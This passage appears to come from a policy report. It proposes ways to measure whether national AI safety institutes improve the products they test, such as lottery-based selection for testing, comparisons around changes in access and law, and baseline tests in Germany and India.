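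Institutes could also run experiments. Suppose an institute wants to test 20 domestic AI products but has time for only ten this year. It could choose the ten by lottery and share its findings with their developers, and a separate team could then test all 20 at the end of the year. A difference between the two groups would be good evidence of the institute's effect, since chance alone decided which developers received help. The institute would have to report any serious danger immediately, even in a product it had not chosen. The method would work best for products with separate developers and separate code, because a repair to a shared model would help both groups.

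Sudden changes in access and law provide weaker tests. Researchers could compare models that British staff tested before release with those the staff couldn't get in September 2026, but there would be very few models, and they and their developers would differ in other ways. Researchers could also compare developers' behavior before and after the EU's enforcement powers began. A change in the model itself would reach other markets too, so the rest of the world would make a poor comparison group. Release dates and risk documents might be more useful, because a company can vary those by country.

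To find out why institutes resemble each other, researchers would need to trace how governments designed them. Das and Guha list evidence that could reveal copying, including borrowed templates, technical assistance, shared professional networks and policymakers' design decisions. For example, drafts and interviews could show whether Japanese officials considered alternatives to the British model or adopted it because the prime minister wanted something similar.

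Researchers have only a short time left to measure conditions in Germany and India before the national institutes there start testing models. Neither institute has a public record of testing yet. Researchers could test a sample of locally built products now, along with popular foreign models in German, Hindi and Tamil, and repeat the tests every year. They should also publish in advance how much improvement they expect and by when. If domestic products improved much faster than similar products in countries without an institute, that would be some evidence that the new institutes were helping. If the foreign models improved equally in all countries, the cause would more likely be their developers' own work or another organization's tests.
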